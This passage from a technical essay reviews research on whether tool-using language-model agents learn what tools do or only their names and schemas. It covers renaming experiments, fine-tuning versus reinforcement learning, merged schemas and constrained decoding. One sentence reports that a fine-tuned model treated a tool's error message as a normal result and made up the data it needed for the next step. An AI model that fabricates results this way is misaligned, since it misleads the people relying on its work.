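- It writes `click` out of habit, even though the prompt lists only `press`.

Calls to the old name are easy to count in a transcript, which makes habit the easiest of these to detect.

### Renaming the actions in 16 environments

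Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, using 16 environments from two collections of agent tasks, AgentBench and AgentGym. The tasks include household chores in a text world, online shopping, database queries and simulated science experiments. The paper studies supervised fine-tuning on trajectories, which are transcripts of a stronger model doing the tasks.

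One set of new action names used synonyms, such as `navigate to` for `go to`, and the other used meaningless symbols, such as `z1` and `z2`. The prompt still described what each action did. A small program translated the new names back before they reached the environment, so everything else worked as before. It rejected the old names with an error message.

If $s_0$ is a model's original score, $s_1$ its score with synonyms and $s_2$ its score with symbols, the score change is

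$$\Delta = \frac{s_1 + s_2}{2} - s_0.$$

The largest change was for AgentLM-14b, a Llama 2 model fine-tuned on transcripts from AgentBench, on the shopping site WebShop. Its score fell from 61.2 to 4.44 with synonyms and 3.08 with symbols:

$$\Delta = \frac{4.44 + 3.08}{2} - 61.2 = -57.44.$$

Models without this fine-tuning mostly did much better. GPT-3.5's average score on WebShop rose by 7.45 points and GPT-4o mini's fell by 7. GPT-5 mini's score fell only from 36.2 to 34.2 with synonyms, but to 1.25 with symbols. Symbols can evidently lower scores on WebShop even for a model that never trained on its transcripts, so the synonym result is better evidence about fine-tuning. Still, GPT-5 mini and AgentLM-14b differ in far more than their training on WebShop.

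The AgentGym experiments are more informative because the researchers fine-tuned four models themselves and tested each one before and after. These are the scores for Qwen3-8B, with the two kinds of renaming averaged:

| Environment | Original names, before → after training | New names, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 10.8 → 86.4 | 13.9 → 82.6 |
| SciWorld (science experiments) | 60.1 → 86.2 | 53.0 → 63.3 |
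| ALFWorld (household chores) | 46.0 → 51.0 | 49.5 → 37.0 |

Training raised the score with the original names on all three benchmarks, but that score didn't show how much of the improvement would carry over to new names. On WebShop, nearly all of it did, so the model must have learned a lot about shopping that didn't depend on the word `click`. On SciWorld, less than half carried over. On ALFWorld, training made the model slightly better with the original names and 12.5 points worse with the new ones.

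Gu and colleagues suggest that a model learns what tools do when it has few tools and many examples, and falls back on memorised names when it has many tools and little data. This fits the table, since AgentGym has 3,930 training transcripts for WebShop's two actions and 2,120 for SciWorld's 26. It fits AgentBench less well, because the AgentLM models lost about 50 points on WebShop, which has two actions and 351 transcripts there, but less than 10 on a knowledge-graph environment with seven actions and 324 transcripts.

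The transcripts provide direct evidence that agents use old tool names out of habit. In one WebShop task, the agent could use only `find` and `press`. It tried to click on a filter, received an error telling it to use `press`, and then tried to click on a size. On SciWorld with synonyms, the average number of calls to old names per task rose after fine-tuning from 0.15 to 13.2 for Gemma3-4B and from 0.01 to 3.69 for Qwen3-8B.

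Models without the fine-tuning almost never did this, except in an environment for database queries. The "action name" there was the marker that opens a block of SQL code, and several of these models kept writing the standard marker after the researchers had changed it. They had presumably seen it many times in ordinary text about programming. A model can therefore pick up such a habit without any training as an agent.

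### When both names work

To measure the habit separately from its effect on the score, the researchers also made versions of the environments that accepted both the old names and the synonyms. A model that cares only about what an action does should have no strong preference. For task $k$, let $n_{\text{old}}^{(k)}$ and $n_{\text{new}}^{(k)}$ be the number of calls with each kind of name. Over $K$ tasks, Interface Reliance is

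$$\mathrm{IR} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log\frac{n_{\text{old}}^{(k)}+1}{n_{\text{new}}^{(k)}+1}\right).$$

A value of 1 means no preference, and 3 means the model used the old names about three times as often as the synonyms. The logarithm stops one long task from dominating the result. If a model makes 20 old calls and no new ones in one task, and a single new call in another, the two ratios are 21 and 0.5. Their ordinary average is 10.75, but the formula gives about 3.2. The researchers ran every test twice, once with the old names listed first and once with the synonyms first, in case the model preferred whichever came first.

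On SciWorld, fine-tuning raised Interface Reliance from 0.53 to 2.65 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.88 to 7.69 for Gemma3-4B. But on AgentBench's version of WebShop, where AgentLM-14b lost 57 points, its Interface Reliance was 1.00 (the paper lists the model as AgentLM-13b here, but it is apparently the same one). It's hard to see why a model that writes `click` out of habit wouldn't prefer `click` when it's available. Perhaps it made very few calls of either kind, which would also give a value near 1, or something else about the new prompt caused the drop. The researchers counted calls to old names only in AgentGym, so this drop, the sharpest in the study, is one of the least well explained.

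More training can strengthen the habit at first and then weaken it slightly. When the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B for eight passes over the AgentBench transcripts, its original score on the database tasks rose early on, while its score with new names fell and its Interface Reliance rose. Later, the score with new names recovered and the preference weakened a little. The recovery was smaller on operating-system tasks, and on SciWorld the gap between the two scores never closed for either of the two models they followed. A developer who stops training as soon as the original score looks good could end up with a model at the point where it handles new names worst.

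### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning compared

All of these agents learned by imitation, whereas developers of frontier models also use reinforcement learning heavily. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods in a July study. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions about places in Beijing using 12 tools that looked up details such as coordinates, phone numbers and ticket prices. They then tested several checkpoints of each copy on 880 questions with altered tools.

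One test replaced a tool's name with a random identifier such as `Tool_a2fb` and kept its description. Another was a trap. The old name stayed in the prompt, but its description now said that the tool did something else, and a tool with a new name did the original job. The averages over three tools, each changed on its own, were:

| Checkpoint | Correct, original names | Correct, random identifier | Rate of calls to the old tool in the trap |
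|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 29.3% | 22.4% | 3.7% |
| Fine-tuning, step 200 | 65.6% | 48.6% | 24.2% |
| Fine-tuning, step 400 | 80.8% | 58.2% | 18.6% |
| Fine-tuning, step 800 | 82.3% | 65.2% | 17.7% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 40 | 54.0% | 52.8% | 3.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 280 | 91.4% | 86.0% | 3.8% |

With random identifiers, the final fine-tuned model lost 17 points and the final reinforcement learning model lost 5. In relative terms, fine-tuning hadn't made the loss worse, since the untrained model lost about a quarter of its correct answers and the final fine-tuned model lost about a fifth. The 17-point drop is therefore not strong evidence that fine-tuning creates a dependence on names. A small model may just find it hard to keep track of a tool whose name has no meaning.

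A much smaller change is more telling. The researchers put a stray "1" into the name of the ticket-price tool, making it `get_1_adult_cost_by_name`. The meaning was still obvious, and neither the untrained model nor the final reinforcement learning model lost more than half a point. The final fine-tuned model lost 15 points, and its share of invalid calls rose from about 0.5% to 17%. The most likely explanation is that it often wrote the name without the "1". (Adding "the" to the name of the distance tool made almost no difference, so even this model could sometimes copy a changed name.)

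The trap results also suggest habit. The fine-tuned model called the old tool roughly five times as often as the untrained one, while the reinforcement learning model called it no more often than before training. The reinforcement learning model's accuracy was still about 23 points lower in the trap than with the original tools, so habit can't be its only problem.

Lv and colleagues write that fine-tuned models become more brittle as training continues. But in their results, the models seem to deteriorate sharply by step 200 and then partly recover. The database tasks in Gu and colleagues' experiment followed a similar course.

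In another test, a tool failed with a message that named its replacement. The reinforcement learning model nearly always switched at once. The fine-tuned model rarely did, and in the researchers' examples it tended to treat the error message as a normal result and make up whatever it needed for the next step. The tools had worked in every transcript it imitated, and it seems to have learned the usual sequence of events as well as the usual names.

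The researchers think reinforcement learning does better because trial and error forces a model to read the tool descriptions. But the tools kept their names throughout this training too, so a model that ignored the descriptions would have earned the same reward. Reinforcement learning may instead have preserved the model's existing habit of reading them, which would explain why its rate of calls to the old tool hardly changed. The training was also gentler, with a learning rate 30 times lower and about a third as many steps, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the method from that of its settings. A much longer run in a single harness might have a different effect.

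### Habit, misunderstanding or a badly written call?

Agents' misunderstanding of tools is easiest to see when a tool has a meaningless name and a vague description. *Live API-Bench* (2025) replaced function names with labels like `func_12`. Agents' performance fell by only about 3% when the functions had detailed descriptions, but to nearly zero in two other sets of tasks, where the tools were more generic and their descriptions harder to interpret. An agent can't choose correctly, however it was trained, if a tool's purpose isn't clear from either its name or its description.

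Small models seem to struggle with odd tool names even when they have a description. In *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025), the score of Llama 3.1-8B fell from 58.1% to 31.9% when the researchers reversed tool names or replaced them with random characters. The score fell only to 48.6% when they swapped the real names among the tools, which made many of the names misleading. The paper attributes the smaller drop to the swapped names still looking like normal tool names. Llama had not been fine-tuned on these tools, so a large drop with meaningless names isn't enough to show that a model memorised the old ones.

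Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence for habit in *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents*. Before testing each model, they measured its preferences for tool names. They removed the list of tools from the prompt, had the model write a call ten times, and recorded how often it used its most common name. If seven out of ten answers to a question about the weather used `get_weather`, the strength of the preference was 0.7. The averages for six models ranged from 0.61 to 0.78, so the models had clear preferences for particular names even when the prompt listed no tools.

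The researchers then offered the model either a tool that matched its preference or an equivalent one with a different name and a rewritten description. Errors rose steadily with the strength of the preference when the tool was renamed, but were rare at any strength when it matched. Unclear names alone probably wouldn't make errors depend so much on how strongly the model preferred another name.

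The same study suggests that writing a tool's arguments incorrectly is a separate problem from choosing the wrong tool. When the researchers renamed a tool's arguments, the two small models they examined most closely made an argument error in 24% to 28% of the calls for which they had chosen the right tool. Five methods designed to reduce tool errors changed how often these models chose the wrong tool, in some cases by 10 points, but changed the rate of argument errors by at most 1.5 points. The invented fields in Pi are also argument errors, although a habit from training may have caused them as well.

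A habit can also be tied to an action rather than its name. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (Luo, Mao and colleagues, 2026) measured the probability that Qwen3.5-4B assigned to various calls for storing and retrieving notes. Giving its file tool a name it had never seen changed the average log-probability per token by at most 0.013, or about 1.3% in probability. Calls to special-purpose memory tools were much less likely in every comparison, and the tools' names didn't explain the difference. The model's preference was for reading and writing files, whatever the tool was called. However, an average over a whole call can hide a larger effect on the few tokens that spell the name. For a call of 40 tokens, a change of 0.013 per token could make the whole call about 40% less likely.

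There are also signs that models' internal activity reflects both what a tool does and what it is called. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026, *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*) averaged a model's internal activity over a few requests for the same tool, then used the difference between two such averages to push the model from one tool to another. In the middle layers of the three models they examined most closely, this worked better than directly raising the probability of the new tool's name, so part of the choice exists before the model settles on a name. The averages worked less well after the researchers renamed the tools, which suggests that the averages also carried some information about the old names.

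The evidence shows that all three failures occur and that fine-tuning on transcripts with fixed names can strengthen habit in particular. It doesn't show that agents learn *only* names, because the fine-tuned Qwen3-8B could hardly have scored above 80 on WebShop with unfamiliar names if it had learned nothing else.

### From small models to frontier models

Most of these results come from models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, fine-tuned on a few hundred or a few thousand transcripts. AgentLM is based on Llama 2, from 2023. Frontier models are far more capable, and their developers may train them on a much wider range of tools. These models should also be better at using an error message that names the correct tool. In the harness experiments by Fan and colleagues, the smallest Nemotron model kept calling tools that no longer existed, while the largest did better without those tools.

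Qi and colleagues also saw this effect in four recent strong models. Replacing a tool with an equivalent one under a different name raised these models' rate of wrong choices from 4–9% to 20–31%, while the rate for the two small models rose from 19–23% to 48–50%. The strong models made fewer mistakes overall, but their error rates rose by a larger factor. These were errors in choosing a tool, and an agent with more turns might have corrected many of them.

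*ToolRobustBench* (2026) found a smaller effect in seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4. Their average success rate was 97.9% under normal conditions, 91.8% after changes to the tool interface, and 45.5% after changes to what the tools returned. An agent's designer might reasonably worry more about bad tool results than about unfamiliar names.

When Gu and colleagues replaced the tool names in AgentGym's version of WebShop with synonyms, GPT-5 mini's score fell from 21.9 to 6.7, even though it made essentially no calls to old names such as `click`. A stronger model's score can therefore drop after a renaming for reasons other than a habit of using the old names.

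Habit could be a bigger problem in frontier models than in these experiments, because frontier models go through far more training and some of it may take place in one harness with one set of tools. But developers can train models to cope with renamed tools, and *One Task, Many Interfaces* (2026) reports some success with this in a fine-tuned agent.

Standard reliability tests don't yet show whether agents learn what a tool does or what it is called. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) found that most models recovered well from tool errors, timeouts and malformed responses, but it didn't test changes to schemas or new versions of an API. None of these studies renamed the editor a frontier coding model was trained on and counted how often the model still called the old name.

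## Is an unfamiliar schema hard because it is new or because of its structure?

A harness builder who replaces a tool the agent was trained on usually changes more than the tool's name. The new tool may combine several old ones, arrange its arguments differently or need several calls where one was enough. If the agent then does worse, it may never have seen such a schema in training, or the schema may be hard for any model. More training on the schema should largely fix the first problem, but the second requires a different schema.

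*Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared models on 32 schemas that all allow the same actions. The results show which schemas are hard for which models, which gives some indication of whether the difficulty comes from novelty or structure.

### One action, 32 schemas

The researchers began with a "native" schema that has one tool for each function. To heat the upstairs of a simulated house to 21 degrees, the model writes:

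```json
{
  "name": "set_thermostat",
  "arguments": {"zone": "upstairs", "mode": "heat", "temperature": 21}
}
```

A program then rewrote the native schema into 31 others, using three families of changes.

**Merging or splitting tools.** A merged schema can put every function for the heating system into a single tool, and the model selects one with an `operation` argument:

```json
{
  "name": "execute",
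  "arguments": {
    "operation": "set_thermostat",
    "set_thermostat::zone": "upstairs",
    "set_thermostat::mode": "heat",
    "set_thermostat::temperature": 21
  }
}
```

Splitting moves an argument into the tool's name. The model might call `set_thermostat_mode_heat` and give only the zone and temperature.

The schema for one tool might change form by wrapping the three arguments in an object called `options`, listing them in another order, dropping the descriptions or renaming the tool `climate_set_thermostat`.

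Three versions spread one action over several calls. In the transaction version, the model opens a transaction, sets the zone, mode and temperature in three separate calls, and then commits, so one call becomes five. In another, it first exchanges the word "upstairs" for a reference code. In the third, called schema discovery, it has to request a list of functions and their arguments before it can use any.

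Whatever the schema, a translator $D_i$ converts the model's calls back into native actions. To check schema $S_i$, the researchers took the correct native actions $a^*$ for a task, rewrote them as calls $\tau_i^*$ in the new schema, and ran those calls. The schema passed only if

$$D_i(\tau_i^*) = a^*$$

and the simulated devices ended in the same state. About 50,000 of these checks exposed three programming errors before the researchers tested any models, and none afterwards.

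The 2,748 tasks cover 12 domains, such as home heating, calendars and car navigation, with 168 functions in total. A task needs between one and six native actions, and the request often includes irrelevant remarks. The agent succeeds only if it carries out exactly the right actions with the right values. If a call doesn't fit the schema, the agent gets an error message and can try again. Nine open-weight models attempted the tasks with all 32 schemas. Two closed models, GPT-6 Luna and GLM-5.3-Flash, attempted them with only 13 of the schemas.

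The researchers wrote these tools themselves, so the models had probably never seen them. The native schema is familiar only in style, which gives each function its own named tool and a short list of arguments. The study therefore tests whether models depend on a style of schema, a broader question than whether a coding model depends on the editor it trained with.

### What each change cost

Success ranged from zero to 97% across the models and schemas. Google's Gemma-4-12B solved 79% of the tasks with the native schema but none with fully merged tools. Both closed models' scores varied by 32 points across schemas.

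Changing the form of a single tool had the least effect. Wrapping the arguments in an object, reordering them or removing the descriptions changed no open-weight model's score by more than 4 points. Meaningless tool names also had little effect, except on the smallest Qwen2.5 model. Nesting alone is therefore unlikely to cause the errors in Pi's edit tool, though the comparison is limited because setting a thermostat requires none of the escaping that a long code edit does.

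Splitting tools was also mostly harmless, even when it produced more than ten times as many. Full merging lowered success by a median of 19 points for the nine open-weight models (the rounded results below give 17). The size of the loss depended heavily on how the merged tool took its arguments. Liu and colleagues compared three arrangements:

- In the flat arrangement, shown above, every argument has its function's name as a prefix.
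- The nested arrangement has an `operation` field and one `arguments` object that all the functions share.
- In the union arrangement, each function has its own object, and the model selects a function by filling in that object.

These are the native scores and the changes in points after full merging:

| Model | Native | Flat | Nested | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 77% | −41 | −45 | −74 |
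| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 77% | −70 | −73 | −74 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53% | −17 | −19 | −36 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 77% | −22 | −41 | −39 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 76% | −1 | −33 | −22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74% | −5 | −28 | −24 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 79% | −79 | −55 | −3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 84% | −1 | −64 | −2 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 83% | −4 | −61 | −6 |

Actions that took several calls were the hardest for most of the older open-weight models. With schema discovery, six of the seven older models solved 3% to 29% of the tasks, while the two newer Qwen3.5 models handled both schema discovery and transactions well. The closed models had more trouble with schemas that listed the functions of all 12 domains at once.

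Newer models may be less robust than these results suggest. When Liu and colleagues rewrote the tools of BFCL, an established function-calling benchmark, Qwen3.5-27B lost 67 points under full merging, compared with 1 point on their own tasks. It lost 26 to 44 points on three other sets of tasks from existing benchmarks and 16 on a fourth. In these tests, the harness dropped invalid calls without returning an error message or allowing a second attempt. The benchmarks' tools also differ from the researchers' own, so it's unclear how much of the loss came from the missing feedback.

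### How the calls failed

Liu and colleagues sorted the failures into seven types. In three of them, the agent did too little, did too much, or used wrong values, all without triggering an error. The other four were looping until the turn limit, breaking the transaction procedure, choosing a tool from the wrong group, and getting stuck after a rejected call.

The type of failure depended mostly on the schema. Agents with fully merged tools tended to get stuck after rejected calls, those using transactions broke the procedure, and those using schema discovery wrote wrong values. The exceptions were Qwen2.5-7B, which carried out too many actions with almost every schema, and Gemma-4-12B, which looped whenever it had a merged tool.

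In a sample of 150 failures, drawn about evenly across models and schemas, a program labeled 45 as broken transactions or agents stuck after rejections. For the other five failure types, the program's label matched the majority label from three language models in 77% of the cases where there was a majority, so the labels are better for comparing schemas than for explaining individual failures.

A more informative test separates choosing the wrong action from writing the right action in the wrong form. The researchers rescored the agents, running each invalid call as the native action it seemed to express. With fully merged tools, this raised the success rate of Qwen3-30B-A3B by 69 points, from about 7% to 76%, almost exactly its native score. Qwen3-4B gained 38 points and also came close to its native score. Both models had usually chosen the right action. Their typical mistake was to call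 a function such as `set_thermostat` directly when the schema required them to go through `execute`.

This looks like a habit. The models read the function's name in the list of operations and treated it as a tool, so they seem to have learned the general convention that each function has its own tool. They can't have memorised the tool names, because the researchers had invented the tools.

*Notation Matters* (2026), a study of compact alternatives to JSON, describes a similar tendency. In its pilot runs, models fell back on JSON when asked to write only one field of a tool call in a new notation, so the researchers asked for the whole response, or the whole tool call, in that notation.

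### What the pattern across models suggests

If a schema causes trouble for models from several developers, its structure is a natural explanation, because the models' training probably differs in many ways. If only one family has trouble, the schema can't be too hard for models in general, and that family's training is a more likely cause. The merged tools provide examples of both cases.

Gemma-4-12B scored zero with the flat arrangement, but Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-32B and both Qwen3.5 models lost at most 5 points. Gemma also scored 76% with the union arrangement, so it can use a merged tool. Its problem is with tools that have an `operation` field, and something in its training could easily be responsible.

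A score of zero can also come from a software problem. *DCAS* (2026) tested four fine-tuned coding models in four harnesses, and each did worse in at least one harness it hadn't trained in. One model, SWE-Lego-Qwen3-32B, solved only 8.4% of its tasks in OpenCode because OpenCode couldn't parse its tool-call format, though the calls themselves may have been sensible. Liu and colleagues left out one standard way of writing merged schemas for this reason, but they tested only one Gemma model, so it is hard to rule out a similar problem there.

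The nested arrangement lowered every model's score by 19 to 73 points, which suggests that the schema itself is hard. MCP, a widely used standard for connecting models to tools, uses the same shape. But the difficulty may come less from writing nested calls than from missing information. In the researchers' example, `temperature` and `heat_to` sit side by side in the shared object, and nothing indicates which function takes which argument. The flat arrangement gives this information in its prefixes. The nested schema is also the shortest of the three, averaging about 830 tokens, compared with 1,300 for flat and 1,815 for union.

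Two schemas can allow the same actions without giving the model the same information. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes the open-source models of that name, reports that early versions of the software for converting tool definitions to more compact formats left out or distorted some of the information in the original JSON. An agent that fails with such a schema may fail because of those errors, not because of a bad habit or difficulty with the format.

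Transactions are harder partly because they need more calls. An average task has 2.8 native actions with 2.4 arguments each. Each action needs one call to open the transaction, one per argument and one to commit, so the total is

$$2.8 \times (1 + 2.4 + 1) \approx 12.3 \text{ calls}.$$

Qwen3-4B solved 77% of the tasks with the native schema. If every failure came from a single call going wrong at random, each call would succeed with probability $0.77^{1/2.8} \approx 0.91$, and the expected score with transactions would be $0.91^{12.3} \approx 0.31$. The actual score was 28%. This calculation probably exaggerates the effect, because misunderstanding a request is one mistake however many calls follow, and an agent can retry a rejected call. But it shows that a long procedure can lower scores substantially even when the syntax is familiar. The drop isn't inevitable, since Qwen2.5-32B scored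 77% with transactions, slightly above its native score.

Another experiment better separates structure from novelty. Liu and colleagues merged all 168 functions into 12 tools with uninformative names such as `group_07`, grouping related functions together in one version and grouping functions at random in the other. The syntax and the number of tools were the same, so the two versions should have been about equally new to the models. Llama-3.1-8B solved 60% of the tasks with related groups and 14% with random ones. Related groups were better for seven of the eight models, by 6 to 46 points, while Gemma scored near zero with both. Each task stays within one domain, so related groups put all its functions in the same tool, while random groups make the model search several. So structure can matter a great deal even when novelty is roughly constant.

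### Why the pattern can't settle the question

Developers may train their models on different tasks but still use similar schemas. If nearly all of them use one named tool per function, a merged tool would be new to their models, which might all fail with it for that reason. The same could be true of edit formats. In tests by Glukhov and colleagues, the larger models from all four developers did better with search-and-replace blocks than with unified diffs, but all four developers could have trained on something similar to search-and-replace.

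Failures confined to one model family can also mislead. The Qwen3 models struggled with flat merged tools and the Qwen3.5 models didn't. Alibaba may have trained the newer family on a wider range of schemas, or the newer models may be better at following instructions. The newer models also ran with a thinking phase, which may have helped. Liu and colleagues didn't know which schemas any of the 11 models had seen in training, so they couldn't separate these explanations.

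The probability that a model assigns to a correct sequence of calls approximates its familiarity with a schema. For each of the nine open-weight models, the schemas were ranked by this probability and by actual success. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.52, where 1 would mean they were identical. Familiarity may therefore contribute to the difficulty, but it is at best a partial explanation, and a schema's structure also affects this probability.

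Models' behaviour on very simple instructions was only slightly more predictive, with a correlation of 0.57. Six of the seven older models followed the schema discovery procedure on at least two-thirds of isolated instructions but solved few of the full tasks. A sample of 100 real tasks gave a correlation of 0.81. For a builder choosing between schemas, a trial on real tasks is more useful than knowing why a schema is hard.

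### Training one model on each format

Cheng and colleagues trained copies of one base model on different edit formats, so all the copies had the same earlier training. To separate the effect of a format's novelty from the effect of its structure, an experiment would also have to test every copy on every format.

Let $s_{f,g}$ be the success rate of the copy trained on format $f$ and tested on format $g$. For two formats $A$ and $B$, the difference in difficulty that remains after practice is

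$$s_{A,A} - s_{B,B}.$$

The penalty for an unfamiliar format is the average drop when each copy switches to the other's format. This is half the combined penalty defined for Cursor's two edit formats.

Suppose the copy trained on separate tools scores 80% with separate tools and 40% with merged ones, while the copy trained on merged tools scores 65% with separate tools and 70% with merged ones. When each copy uses the format it was trained on, the score is 10 points lower with merged tools. Switching to the other format lowers the first copy's score by 40 points and the second's by 5, an average of 22.5.

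Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*, came close to this design with ALFWorld's household chores. Their original schema had 13 tools, with calls such as `Go(receptacle="drawer 1")`. A merged version had five, and the same action became `ReceptacleControl(action="navigate_to", target="drawer 1")`. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on the original schema only, using two methods of reinforcement learning, GRPO and GiGPO. In their simplest harness, the success rates were:

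| Model | Original schema | Merged schema |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 7.4% | 13.5% |
| After GRPO | 55.6% | 2.7% |
| After GiGPO | 81.0% | 33.2% |

The untrained model did slightly better with the merged schema than with the original, so the merged schema doesn't seem to be inherently harder. After GRPO, the model scored 53 points lower with the merged schema than with the original, and lower than it had with the merged schema before training. This is strong evidence that training on one schema can create the gap. Renaming the tools without merging them lowered the GRPO model's score by only about 1 point, so new names alone don't explain the drop.

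GiGPO, by contrast, improved performance with both schemas, but much more with the one used in training. With the merged schema, 81% of the GiGPO model's calls were invalid. In examples of its failures, it invented tools such as `GoTo` and `GoToLocation`, which were in neither schema. A second harness gave fuller tool descriptions and listed the available tools at every step. A GiGPO model trained and tested in that harness scored 86.9% with the original schema and 69.6% with the merged one. So even a dependence that comes from training can vary a lot with the information the harness provides.

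Kim and colleagues didn't train a copy of the model on the merged schema, so their experiment can't show whether that schema would still be harder after equal training. The untrained scores are also so low that a real difference in difficulty could be hard to see.

Cheng and colleagues tested each copy only on its own format, so their results measure the difficulty that remains after practice, not the effect of switching formats. They repeated part of the comparison with three base models, and rewriting a whole function beat a diff with three lines of context with all three, by 1.9 to 2.9 points. This consistency makes it less likely that one model's earlier training explains the result. But all three had already trained on ordinary code, which could favour whole functions.

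Andrejev (2026), in *Diffs vs. Whole Files*, trained a small model from scratch, mainly on Dart code, then fine-tuned one copy to write whole files and another to make a series of search-and-replace edits. An automatic check for code errors passed 80% of the whole-file copy's results and 35% of the search-and-replace copy's. For a small Qwen model that could already program, the figures were 90% and 50%. The search-and-replace copies were fine-tuned on about ten times as many tokens, so a lack of practice probably doesn't explain the gap. However, the model trained from scratch was trained on ordinary source code before either format, and Andrejev didn't test the copies on each other's formats.

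*SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* (2026) tested models trained on Glaive, a dataset made up largely of single calls, on another dataset, xLAM. They scored 64.8%, while untrained models averaged 73.7%. But the two datasets differ in their tasks as well as their formats, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the schema. Liu and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3-4B on single schemas and tested them on others, but this covers only some combinations of training and test schemas, for one small model.

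## What a harness can correct without retraining the model

Most harness builders can't retrain the models they use, but they can stop a model from writing an invalid call, repair the call before running it, rename the tools, or change the transcript that the model continues from. Which of these helps depends on whether the problem is the call's form or its content, and whether a habit comes from training or from earlier in the same session.

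### How a grammar blocks an invented field

In a strict mode, the provider turns a tool's schema into a grammar, a set of rules for what text may come next. At each step, the sampler sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero and scales up the rest. If the model gives token $s$ the probability $P(s)$, and the grammar allows the set of tokens $V$, the new probability of an allowed token is

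$$P'(s) = \frac{P(s)}{\sum_{v \in V} P(v)}.$$

Strict mode can prevent errors like the one Opus 4.8 sometimes made with Pi's edit tool, where it added a field such as `requireUnique`. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* and Anthropic's *Structured outputs* explain that both companies' strict modes write fields in a fixed order and allow no extra ones. Suppose the model has just finished the value of `newText`, the last field, and assigns an 80% probability to a closing brace and 20% to a comma. Strict mode's grammar forbids the comma, so the brace's probability rises to 100% and the model can't start another field.

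The grammar allows almost any text inside the quotation marks, so an edit call is still valid if the model misquotes the text to be replaced. A search call is also valid when the model should have made an edit, as long as the arguments fit the search tool's schema.

For tools that take plain text instead of JSON, OpenAI lets developers supply their own grammar. The one for V4A patches has this rule for the lines in a change:

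```
change_line: ("+" | "-" | " ") /(.*)/ LF
```

The first part matches the marker at the start of the line. `/(.*)/` then matches any text up to the line break, `LF`, so the grammar can't check whether a context line is in the file.

A JSON grammar can't apply to the whole response, because the response also has to include the model's reasoning and messages to the user. With the gpt-oss models' harmony format, the software turns the grammar on when it reaches the marker. The tool's name comes before the marker, so the software can also pick the right schema. The word `json` and the arguments come after it. *Structural Tag Usage*, from the constrained-decoding library XGrammar, describes the general technique, in which a chosen trigger switches the output from free text to constrained text.

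This only works if the marker appears. In a Hugging Face discussion, a user pointed out that the template that writes earlier gpt-oss calls into the prompt seemed to include the word `json` without the marker. If the model copied that form, software that relies on the marker to start constraining output would leave the next call unconstrained.

### Limits on schemas

OpenAI recommends always using strict mode, but the shell, planning and image tools in its guide to GPT-5.3-Codex all have it turned off. One possible reason is that strict mode makes every argument required, so the model has to write `null` for any it doesn't need. The shell tool has five arguments but normally requires only the command, so a simple strict call would contain four `null` values. Turning on strict mode can therefore move a call further from its trained format. This can't be the whole reason, because the image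 tool's only argument is already required.

Anthropic limits strict tool schemas more tightly than OpenAI does. A request can include at most 20 strict tools, which together can have at most 24 optional arguments and 16 arguments that accept more than one type. Even a request within these limits can fail if the combined grammar is too complex or takes more than 180 seconds to compile. OpenAI allows up to 5,000 fields and 10 levels of nesting. A harness that supports both companies' models may need separate schemas, because OpenAI makes an argument optional by letting it accept `null`, and each such argument counts toward Anthropic's limit of 16.

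Anthropic suggests reserving strict mode for tools where an invalid call causes real problems. A coding agent's file editor is an obvious candidate.

Anthropic says that even in strict mode, the output may not match the schema if Claude refuses the request or reaches the token limit, which could cut off a long edit. Claude may also capitalise a fixed option differently from the schema.

### Can constrained decoding make answers worse?

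Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, argue that blocking tokens doesn't by itself lower quality. Let $p$ be the probability that the unconstrained model writes the correct answer, and let $Z_t$ be the share of probability on allowed tokens at step $t$ of that answer. With the grammar, the probability becomes

$$p' = \frac{p}{\prod_t Z_t} \geq p,$$

because no $Z_t$ is greater than 1. If the model had a 60% chance of writing the correct call, and the grammar blocked only a comma with 20% probability along the way, the chance would rise to $0.6/0.8 = 75\%$. The proof assumes that the correct answer fits the grammar and that the prompt and the reasoning before the answer stay the same.

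The researchers tested eleven open-weight models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. One task was to join the last letters of several names. Six Qwen models reasoned freely, and a larger model then extracted the answer. Constraining only the extraction raised accuracy by about 3 to 6 points. Reasoning inside a JSON field was often worse than reasoning freely. Qwen3.5-9B averaged 77% when it reasoned inside the field, with large differences between prompts, and 90% with free reasoning and constrained extraction. Nguyen and colleagues attribute such gaps mainly to the different prompts and output formats.

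These were reasoning problems, but there is some evidence for tool calls too. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* reports that restricting Qwen2.5-7B to valid tool names raised its rate of correct choices from 49.5% to 78.1% on the RoTBench benchmark. Results on a second benchmark, MetaTool, were mixed.

The proof's assumptions can fail in practice. *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026) points out that a grammar that allows only a list of tool names excludes the correct answer whenever the model should not call a tool. OpenAI's default setting avoids this by letting the model answer without a call, but developers can also require one.

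A grammar can also interrupt the model's reasoning, which the proof treats as fixed. In *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026), switching to the grammar too early lowered results on school mathematics problems by more than 30%. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) warns that for models with fewer than 3 billion parameters, following a rigid schema can be a substantial part of the work, and that they may give a wrong answer in a valid format.

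OpenAI similarly warns that a badly designed custom grammar can push the model out of distribution, so that it writes long or repetitive text that is valid but wrong. OpenAI suggests fixes such as explaining the grammar in the tool's description, adding examples and using more reasoning. A grammar can force a model to use an unfamiliar format, but the model may still need help to use it well.

### Repairing a call after the model has written it

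A harness can also leave the model's output unconstrained and fix small mistakes in a tool call before running it. This works with any provider and avoids another round trip to the model.

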